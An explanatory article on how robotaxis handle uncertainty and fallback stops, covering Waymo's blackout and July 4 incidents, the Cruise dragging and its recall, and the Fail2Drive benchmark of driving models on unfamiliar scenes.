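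Waymo's hotline for first responders became a second bottleneck. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the car near Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo had some warning of this weakness from another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline and the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

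The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending service prevents new trips, but it does not move the cars already waiting, and a car returning to its depot may have to cross more dark junctions.

Robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as independent. Staff who take the next request from a general pool may free a car at the back of a line while the one at the front still can't move.

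More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the others. SFCTA counted at least 63 of these cars, though Waymo says some had parked out of the way of traffic.

The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that cars could lose contact with remote staff. Lost connections may have contributed, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Waymo also says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. A car stopped at a junction is therefore more likely to have been waiting a long time for an answer than to have lost its connection, unless traffic left it nowhere to go.

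Koopman told Fortune that the outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo manager Sam Cooper told a city hearing in March that the company had not immediately cancelled trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

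Koopman is right that Waymo lacked enough help for so many cars, but the software's design helped create the demand for it. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment as a precaution, which made sense for a single uncertain car at a dark signal, and kept them as the fleet grew.

### Why a sufficient staff can suddenly be too small

In a hypothetical example, a company has 800 cars in a city and 20 agents to help them. Each request takes an agent one minute, so the team can answer 1,200 an hour.

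| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in service | 800 | 800 |
| Requests per moving car per hour | 0.5 | 3 |
| Requests per hour if every car is moving | 400 | 2,400 |
| Answers the team can give per hour | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Cars waiting or receiving help at any moment | About 7 | About 400 |

On an ordinary day, the requests have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked lorry on one street and a fallen branch on another. They keep about seven of the 20 agents busy on average. Some requests will arrive together by chance, but only about one in 40,000 would find all 20 agents busy, according to a standard queueing formula.

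In the blackout, the cars send requests twice as fast as the team can answer them. The queue grows, but a waiting car sends no new requests, so it stops growing once enough of the fleet is standing still:

*(800 − stopped cars) × 3 = 1,200, so stopped cars = 400*

Half the fleet is then waiting at any moment, and each wait lasts about 20 minutes. If the scenes are confusing enough to take an agent two minutes each, the same calculation gives 600 stopped cars and an hour's wait.

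The company would need more than 40 agents to keep up with requests during the blackout, and most of them would have little to do on other days. Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. If each car sent only one an hour, the original 20 agents could handle all 800 cars with little delay.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a related problem, in which one car's request creates a large batch of tasks because many agents assess different versions of what might happen next. The paper found that sharing remote staff among cars is substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in each one. In the model, the number of agents increases in proportion to the batch size.

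In Daw and colleagues' model, each batch of work comes from a single car, so the model does not directly describe a blackout. But they note that disasters can also create large batches. By analogy, a robotaxi company should plan for the number of cars that could need help during one event, because an average over ordinary days is almost useless for estimating that number.

### What Waymo changed after the blackout

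By the end of January, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests about dark signals. It had also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in such requests, which should let staff respond sooner. At the March hearing, the company described more training for its hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems. It declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

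Marking the region should help most because it reduces the number of requests rather than only speeding up the answers. But it also removes some of the human checks. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where cars had to follow the officer instead of treating the dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that crosses more decisively because it knows about the blackout must still recognise and obey these hand signals, which an Austin police lieutenant said Waymo's cars often failed to do.

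These changes mostly concern dark traffic signals. The next event that immobilised dozens of Waymos in San Francisco did not involve a blackout.

### The Fourth of July, 2026

More than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks. Waymo had sent an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreed to restrict where riders could hail its cars. The city's fire chief told The Star that Waymo also had a team that could take manual control of any car that got stuck.

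Reports of stalled Waymos reached the centre more than two hours before the fireworks show began at 9:30 p.m. Several had run out of power, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. More than 30 Waymos became stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Cars blocked junctions, some drivers waited behind them for more than three hours, and the gridlock trapped city shuttle buses. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported no injuries.

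Waymo's cars were one cause of the July 4th congestion, but not the only one. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that more people than expected came to the city, many in their own cars. Uber's letter singled out obstructions by Waymos, but Uber competes with Waymo for riders. Waymo acknowledged that its cars had contributed to the congestion, and pointed out that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches.

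In hindsight, Waymo's preparations had clear limits. Restricting pick-up points has little effect on cars already carrying passengers through the area. A team that can move cars manually has to reach them first, and the traffic that traps the cars can also delay the team.

Waymo said the batteries died while the cars were stuck in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). If a stationary car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, three hours in a jam would use 9 kilowatt-hours, about a tenth of a 90-kilowatt-hour battery. If those figures are roughly right, the cars that ran out of power were already low on charge when the traffic stopped. Waymo could reduce that risk by charging its cars before a major event and sending them away from the crowd while they still have plenty of charge.

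At least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks that night. One was empty and caught fire, according to *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026). Rose Peterson and her fiancée were riding in the other, which had stopped at a junction when a man ran into the road, put down a firework and lit it. The car drove over the firework as it exploded, and continued until it stalled at another junction.

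Peterson said the car did not appear to slow down or react (NBC Palm Springs, *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July Incidents*, 2026). Her account does not show whether the software missed the firework or detected it and treated it as harmless. Either way, more agents could have helped only if the car had requested assistance.

### Why a car may not request help

A neural network can give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data. A typical classifier gives each possible label a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose the only two labels for a small object on the road are "harmless debris" and "hazard", and a lit firework gets scores of 6 and 1. Then

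*confidence in "harmless debris" = e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e¹) ≈ 99.3%*

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the object is unlike anything in training. The 99.3% reflects how much better one label fits than the other, even if neither fits well. If the firework is roughly the size and shape of a drinks can, and the training data contains many cans but no fireworks, the planner may receive a high-confidence instruction to ignore it.

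Engineers can add a novelty detector, which estimates whether a scene is too unfamiliar for the car to rely on its usual response. The simplest kind uses the classifier's confidence and raises an alert when no label gets a high probability. It can catch a blurred object that might be a dog or a bag, but it would miss the firework in this example.

Another method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. Training pushes the models towards the same answer on familiar scenes, but their answers may differ on unfamiliar ones. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that a scene is unfamiliar, but agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right. If all the training examples of small objects on the road were harmless, every model could learn to ignore small objects, including dangerous ones. Running several models also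 takes more computing power.

A detector can instead measure how far a scene is from the training data. It usually compares the network's internal description of the scene, a long list of numbers, with those of training examples. This might catch the firework even when the classifier's confidence is high. But the network may have learned to discard the detail that matters, such as whether a person is holding up a stop sign or only leaning on its pole. The detector can also flag things that are new but irrelevant to driving, such as an unusual mural.

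Koopman writes that getting a robotaxi to recognise when it needs help is "far from a solved problem".

Even a good detector of novel scenes would produce mostly false alarms, because such scenes are rare. Suppose 100 scenes in a million are novel, and a detector catches 90% of them but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. It would give 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, and miss 10 novel scenes.

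*share of alerts that are true = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%*

An agent who answers these alerts will find nothing unusual in about eleven out of twelve. That could encourage careless answers, and the car may stop or slow down unnecessarily while it waits for a reply.

The false alarms also take up the agents' time. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the 800 cars in the queue example get through a million scenes in about three and a half hours. The detector then adds a little over 300 requests an hour, which the 20 agents can handle. If engineers made it sensitive enough to catch 99% of novel scenes, but it raised a false alarm on 1% of the rest, it would miss one novel scene instead of 10. It would also send about 2,900 requests an hour, well over twice what the team can answer. A company with a fixed number of agents may therefore have to accept some missed hazards to keep its cars moving.

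If one scene in ten is novel during a citywide emergency, the original detector gives 90,000 true alerts and only 900 false ones per million scenes. Nearly every alert is now correct, but the agents cannot answer them all.

### Koopman's conditions and Waymo's view

Koopman describes current robotaxis as a hybrid of a computer driver and a human one, and lists four conditions for this to be safe. The car has to detect when it needs help. The remote assistant has to understand the scene, which may require reviewing earlier events, such as the car passing a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. The company has to ensure that its assistants rarely make dangerous mistakes, because the software often cannot detect them.

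The blackout mainly violated the condition about time, since the cars sent requests but agents could not answer quickly enough. The cars that drove over fireworks seem not to have detected that they needed help. In Austin, a Waymo passed a loading school bus because an agent gave it a wrong answer, even though the company says its software can reject bad suggestions.

Waymo calls the agents' role "advice, not control". This is fair for braking and steering, which the car does itself, and for avoiding collisions, which cannot wait for an answer from another continent. It is less convincing for confirmation requests, because a car that stays at a dark signal until an agent responds is in effect waiting for permission. Koopman disputes that such advice is optional and considers the agents essential to safety. The blackout supports him, because the service could not run normally without prompt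 answers.

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center and formerly advised NHTSA, called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman also want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to LexisNexis' *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. The queue example supports such a rule because the number of cars that one event can stop grows with the fleet, even if each car becomes more reliable on ordinary days.

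San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that companies test with local agencies, and to release data on where and how long robotaxis stop. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, told the March hearing that state law requires a response within 30 seconds, whereas one dispatcher had spent roughly 50 minutes on the phone. Regulators would have to measure response times during emergencies, because a company's yearly average could look excellent even if nobody answered on the night of a blackout.

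## The Cruise dragging of 2023 and unsafe stops since: when the fallback adds danger

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was then Waymo's main competitor. The car pulled over as part of its fallback, which was meant to take it out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.

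### How the robotaxi hit her

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and included the firm's analysis in a report filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

The empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side, where a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

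| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She enters the crosswalk | About 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
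| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 after | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | It stops for the last time | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds and correctly predicted that she would leave the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi kept accelerating while she crossed, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, as Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The software's forecasts for her and the Nissan then began to indicate that the two would collide. The planner compared each forecast with the robotaxi's own path but did not check whether the Nissan might hit her.

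After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It last labelled her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and it braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman thinks it had time to stop, and Exponent's measurements support him. The robotaxi travelled roughly 75 feet between the two collisions at about 18 mph, and Exponent calculated that it needed only about 21.5 feet to stop, including the delay in the brakes. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is more convincing, because a person needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

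### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over, depending on what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). The software located the impact from the positions of objects it had been tracking just before. The woman was so low and so close to the front of the car that its lidar detected little of her except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact.

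The robotaxi was programmed to respond to a side impact like this by stopping in the outermost lane. If it had correctly identified a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not accept its position. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

One of the car's cameras recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Its mistake was misjudging where she was. Exponent found that the failure to classify her legs did not affect the response, because after a collision Cruise's software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person.

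Pulling over suits many common collisions. If another driver scrapes a robotaxi's side, moving to the kerb clears the lane and protects the passengers from the traffic behind. In this case, though, the software chose the manoeuvre from the same faulty information that had made it misread the collision. The risk is a product:

*chance of a dangerous fallback = chance of misreading the collision × chance of not catching the mistake before moving*

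A separate check that caught nine in ten misreadings would cut this risk tenfold, but a check that relies on the same object tracks will probably repeat the mistake and reduce the risk very little.

Separate software that monitored the wheels eventually stopped the car. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel turned at a different rate from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability, without detecting that anyone was underneath. Without this check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

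A remote assistant connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for advice, and suggests that Cruise may have preferred to pull over quickly because the public had criticised robotaxis for blocking traffic. A short wait would probably have been enough. One assistant later recalled seeing the woman land on the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

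People lying directly in front of a moving car are rare in driving data, so the scene was probably out of distribution for the software that tracked the pedestrian. The published analysis omits the details needed to confirm this. More examples of people on the ground might have improved the tracking, but they would not have corrected the map or added a check before the car moved. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her. He argues that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety work.

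### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxi service

Cruise's recall covered 950 driverless systems. The company updated the collision software and said that, with the new version, the car would have stayed stopped on 2 October. Cruise did not explain whether the software had become better at locating people or just less likely to move the car after a collision.

Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet drove almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). A fleet driving that much with the same defect would have such a collision about once every 3 to 30 weeks.

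Cruise never tested the repair on the road without safety drivers. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had not mentioned the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in three meetings. Cruise halted driverless operations everywhere two days after the suspension and later installed the update only in cars with safety drivers.

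In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation the next month, none of Cruise's driving software was in use on public roads.

### Stops at the edge of the service area

Current robotaxis can also create danger by stopping and staying put. On a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where the road had no shoulder. Understanding AI describes what happened next.

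Four vehicles entered the freeway and got around the Waymo. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth driver tried to do the same and hit a pickup in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

The Waymo had left its ODD, so the fallback was supposed to start. But the routing error had already put the car where it could not legitimately continue and had no safe place to stop nearby.

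In March 2026, a passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that roadworks had brought their Waymo to the edge of its service area, where it braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. Several drivers had to swerve around it, but nobody crashed. Waymo told the Miami New Times that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence".

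A stationary car becomes more dangerous the longer it stays, because each arriving driver has to avoid it. Suppose 20 drivers arrive each minute and one in 5,000 fails to avoid the car. Then

*chance of a crash in t minutes = 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)²⁰ᵗ*

The chance is about 0.8% after two minutes but 16% after 45 minutes. A company can therefore reduce the danger by recovering the car sooner, even if the software still stops it in the wrong place. It could also let cars drive slightly beyond the area where they accept trips, so that a car on a detour can reach a kerb instead of stopping at the boundary.

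Before November 2026, Waymo's cars used freeways only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo withdrew from those freeways that month, which for now rules out planned freeway driving and the stops that came with it. But every freeway ramp in those areas is now an edge of the operational design domain (ODD), and a routing error or a detour could still take a car onto one.

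### How often stopping figures in Waymo's crashes

Understanding AI reviewed the reports Waymo submitted to NHTSA between 15 August 2025 and 16 March 2026, and focused on 78 crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where any driver should have stopped. In 24 more, someone hit a stationary Waymo from another direction or ran into a moving one. In two of the other six, including the one on US 101, nobody hit the Waymo. In the remaining four, the fault seemed mixed or unclear.

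The review found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and might share the blame. It hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 mph. The other possible mistakes all involved excessive caution, mostly stopping in the wrong place, braking suddenly or staying stopped too long. The article gives no total but describes about seven such crashes, or roughly 9% of the sample. In one, the Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

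Unsafe stops therefore account for most of Waymo's possible errors in this sample, but few of its serious crashes. However, Waymo wrote the reports, and judging whether a stop was a mistake often required relying on its description. The sample also excludes stops that caused no injury, such as the one in Miami, so it is weak evidence of how often Waymos stop in dangerous places.

One of the four unclear cases is nearly the reverse of the Cruise collision, because the car stayed on a person instead of dragging him. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo that was travelling at 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car. His foot was not broken. Cruise's repaired software might have done the same, since it was changed to stay put to prevent dragging.

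Understanding AI speculates that Waymo's engineers became more cautious about moving after a collision because of what happened to Cruise. That caution is usually right, but in Scottsdale a small movement in the correct direction would have freed the foot. To make that movement, the software would have needed the foot's exact position.

### The trolley tracks in San Diego

On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo became stranded on the tracks at a crossing near San Diego's County Center/Little Italy trolley station while the gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. The danger was the same whether or not anyone was in the car. The car reversed through a gate arm and damaged it, but no train is known to have hit the car, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. Local transport officials responded by calling for more control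 over where driverless cars operate, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026).

Public accounts leave out why the car stopped on the tracks and whether the software or a remote assistant decided to reverse. Breaking the barrier was probably the right choice by then, since a damaged gate arm matters less than a train hitting a car. The earlier mistake may have been entering the crossing without enough room on the far side, which would be a failure of prediction and planning rather than of the fallback.

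Waiting for advice would probably have helped the woman under the Cruise car, but it could be fatal on a rail crossing. If a train arrives 20 seconds after the lights start flashing and a remote assistant takes 30 seconds to answer, the car has to move without an answer. It also has to drive through a solid object, which its planner would normally rule out.

### Whether a confused car can always just stop

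Three simple fallbacks have different effects in different places.

| Place | Stop at once | Pull over | Continue slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | Usually safe, but may block an ambulance | Usually safe if nobody is beside or under the car | Dangerous if the software has lost track of a person |
| Freeway | Traffic may hit the car from behind | Often best, if there is a shoulder and the car can reach it | May reach an exit, but faster traffic has to avoid the car |
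| Rail crossing | A train may hit the car | Works only if the car clears the tracks first | Often best, forwards or backwards, until the car is clear |

Stopping is easiest to justify on a quiet street, where other drivers are going slowly enough to avoid the car. A stopped car also cannot run into anyone. The San Antonio robotaxi would have stayed out of the creek if it had stopped, and the Cruise robotaxi would not have dragged anyone if it had stayed stopped.

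On a freeway, the danger of stopping is being hit from behind. A driver doing 65 mph approaches a stopped car at 65 mph, but a car doing 45 mph at only 20 mph. Collision energy rises with the square of the closing speed, so hitting the stopped car involves about ten times as much energy ((65 ÷ 20)² ≈ 10.6). Continuing to drive is safer than stopping only if the software can still steer and detect what is ahead.

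The braking itself can cause a crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists eight collisions that may have been related to unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said that its cars braked this way much less often than human drivers. Stopping many cars at once adds to the danger, as happened on city streets during San Francisco's power cut. Understanding AI reports that Apollo Go's robotaxis seem to have shut down across Wuhan in April 2026, including on freeways, and that several crashes appear to have followed.

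A rule to stop when uncertain also works only if the software detects the uncertainty. Cruise's software made a definite but wrong classification of the collision, as a side impact, and acted on it. Koopman says a minimal risk condition is "at best, a relative statement", and wants a car to locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves after a collision. That is a good rule for a city street, but a car on a railway line may have to move before it has located everyone.

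Stopping is a sensible default at low speed, but it is not always safe. A better default would depend on the car's location, which the software often still has right when it is wrong about the people and vehicles nearby. Engineers can mark tracks, ramps and lanes without shoulders in advance as places where a car should not stop if it can still move safely. They would also need to keep the map accurate, since a wrong label on a lane's edge helped set the Cruise car moving.

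## The Fail2Drive experiment: measuring the drop on unseen scenes, and whether reasoning models reduce it

Road incidents alone could not prove that a gap in the training data caused a failure, even if operators published that data, because no two scenes on the road differ in only one respect. When a Waymo enters one lane closure but avoids the next, the cones, traffic and light are different, and the software may be newer, so nobody can tell from the two scenes alone which difference mattered.

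*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) tested driving models on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, the simulator most widely used in this research. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road, starting point and traffic. One uses CARLA's standard situations, on which the models had trained, and the other changes a single element. For example, a pedestrian crosses the road in one, and a crocodile crosses at the same place in the other. If a model stops for the pedestrian but not for the crocodile, it probably failed because of the unfamiliar animal.

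The routes average 219 metres, so each has room for only one staged event. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the new scenes but allow models pretrained on web images, so a model may already have seen pictures of some of the unusual obstacles, such as crocodiles.

### What the models scored

The tests were closed-loop, meaning the model's decisions moved the simulated car and determined what its sensors recorded next. An open-loop test only compares the model's chosen path with the one a driver took in a recording, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the model chooses.

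Gerstenecker and colleagues used two main measures. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for crashes and other infractions. The success rate is the share of routes the car finishes without a significant infraction. The researchers also combined the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low.

They ran seven learned models three times each. One of them, TransFuser++, uses a camera and lidar. It succeeded on 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the unfamiliar ones, so its relative drop was

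*(78.5 − 61.1) ÷ 78.5 ≈ 22%*

This drop is the generalisation gap. Across the seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points.

PlanT 2.0 fell further, from 85.0% to 58.0%, even though the simulator gave it the exact positions of surrounding objects. Poor detection therefore cannot explain its failures. The routes were also drivable, since a rule-based driver with similar access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes after the researchers extended it to handle the new scenes.

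A model can have a small gap and still drive poorly. TCP, which uses a single camera, lost less than 1% of its driving score on unfamiliar routes, but it had scored only 24.7 out of 100 on familiar ones.

The 17 types of unfamiliar scene fall into four groups. The table gives the average drop in the combined score for the four strongest models.

| What the car has to do | Scene types | Examples | Average drop |
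|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore something harmless | 5 | Roadworks in another lane, a crowd on the pavement, a printed picture of a child | 4% |
| Slow down or stop for an unfamiliar reason | 5 | An animal crossing, a car braking without brake lights, a partly covered stop sign | 7% |
| Steer around an unfamiliar obstacle | 3 | A car parked at an odd angle, roadworks with parts missing | 34% |
| Respond in a way that training rarely demonstrated | 4 | Waiting at a blocked road, following people who are walking in the lane | 54% |

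The models handled unfamiliar objects fairly well when the right response was familiar, such as braking, but did much worse when they needed a new response.

### Roadworks with a missing sign

In CARLA's standard roadworks, the obstacle comes with a large warning sign and a group of cones, and the car has to change lanes. The researchers removed or replaced some of these items but left the lane blocked.

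Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to zero. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones instead. It scored 100 on the standard version but zero when only the warning sign remained, even though it had the exact position of every object.

The models had apparently learned to associate a particular object with a lane change, but not to check whether the lane was clear. Ordinary training would not discourage this, because if the sign, the cones and the obstruction always appear together, a model that relies on only one of them makes no mistakes during training. Thousands more recordings of the same layout would not help, but a few without the sign might.

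PlanT 2.0 also made the opposite mistake, swerving around a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, apparently because CARLA's roadworks have cones in a similar position.

### A wall with a road printed on it

In another test, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road for 60 seconds, and the car should stop and wait. In one of these scenes, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle but still planned to drive at full speed, and hit it. A Waymo made a similar mistake in the San Antonio flood, when it detected the hazard and drove on.

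The researchers then replaced the vehicles with a large wall. On most of the test routes, the wall showed a life-size photograph of a road. The combined scores of the four strongest models all fell from about 100 to zero.

SimLingo, which uses one front camera, planned a path along the road in the photograph on the wall and identified a car in the picture. At a different wall, it reacted by trying to change lanes, but crashed. TransFuser++ also failed, although its lidar measures the distance to a wall regardless of the picture on it. CARLA's training scenes contain only obstacles that a car can get past, so the models had no examples of waiting for an obstacle to disappear.

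The familiar route paired with the wall has no obstacle, so some of the 54% drop may come from having to react to any hazard, not from the hazard being unfamiliar. The roadworks and animal tests isolate unfamiliarity better because both routes in each pair contain a hazard. The 100 pairs average only about six per type of scene, so a score of zero may come from only a few routes.

### How a mistake leads to unfamiliar situations

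A model can also reach an unfamiliar situation through its own mistake. Many driving models learn by imitating the paths that expert drivers chose in recordings. The experts rarely drift towards the kerb or change lanes at a bad moment, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small mistake therefore puts the model in a slightly less familiar scene, where another mistake is more likely, a problem engineers call compounding error.

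Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second, or 600 in a minute, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake each time. If it always recovers immediately, then

*expected mistakes in a minute = 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06*

If it never recovers, so that every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, then

*expected mistakes in a minute ≈ 0.0001 × 600² ÷ 2 = 18*

Real models fall between these extremes. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure but roughly quadruples the second. An open-loop test would miss the difference because it resets the car to the expert's recorded path before every decision.

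Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *SteerVLA* that when their system changed lanes too early or too aggressively, it could end up in an unexpected position in traffic and fail to recover safely. They think the likely cause is that their training data came mostly from expert demonstrations. A Waymo that has already driven behind a row of freeway cones may face the same difficulty, since recordings of careful drivers seldom show how to get back out.

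### From a description of the scene to a path

One proposed remedy is to give the car knowledge from outside driving data. A vision-language model learns from enormous amounts of web images and text, which cover floods, hay bales and street festivals as well as traffic. Engineers can train such a model further to produce driving actions, and the result is called a vision-language-action model.

SteerVLA uses two of these networks. The first receives an image from the front camera, the car's recent speeds and headings, and a route instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". It writes a short description of nearby road users and then a driving instruction, for example to slow down and move slightly to the right. The second network turns the image and the driving instruction into points along a path, which a conventional controller follows.

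Gao and colleagues give the example of an accident that blocks the road, where the car ahead pulls into the oncoming lane to get around it. The first network should infer that traffic in both directions is now sharing that lane, and instruct the second network to move off cautiously. In principle, the first network can do this without having been trained on this particular accident, because it can combine what it has learned about accidents, lanes and other drivers.

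SteerVLA outscored SimLingo by 90.7 to 85.9 on Bench2Drive, an earlier set of CARLA tests. On 11 types of scene that Gao and colleagues classed as long-tail, it led by 91.9 to 83.9. But Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that benchmarks like this one reuse situations from training. A blocked junction may be rare on real roads but familiar to the model, so these gains are weak evidence of how it handles new scenes.

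### Higher scores and smaller gaps

SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, and its success rate in the original Fail2Drive experiment fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. Only PlanT 2.0 had a larger relative drop. Web knowledge and written reasoning gave SimLingo no obvious advantage in unfamiliar scenes.

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo on the Bench2Drive routes with and without generated text to see when the text helps. It improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small additional network to turn the text on only when it was likely to help. The resulting system, BLUE, generated text for about a fifth of the frames and drove better than SimLingo did with text always on or always off.

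On Fail2Drive, BLUE raised the success rate on both kinds of route but left the gap almost unchanged.

| System | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 |
| SimLingo with BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | 25.0 |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | 14.6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | 21.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7% | 81.0% | 4.7 |
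| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 20.0 |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10.0 |

BLUE improved SimLingo's driving, but did not noticeably help it adapt to new scenes. BevAD, which uses six cameras and trains without language labels, had a much smaller drop on new scenes. This shows that a model can improve on unfamiliar routes without language, but the models differ in too many ways to prove that language is unhelpful.

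*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports the largest reductions in the gap. AutoAgent0 adds software around an existing driving model without retraining it. Separate detectors look for objects that the driving model may have missed. Hand-written rules then check each proposed path for likely collisions, room to drive and progress along the route. If every path fails, a vision-language model chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The rules check that choice too, and if it fails, the vision-language model can choose again.

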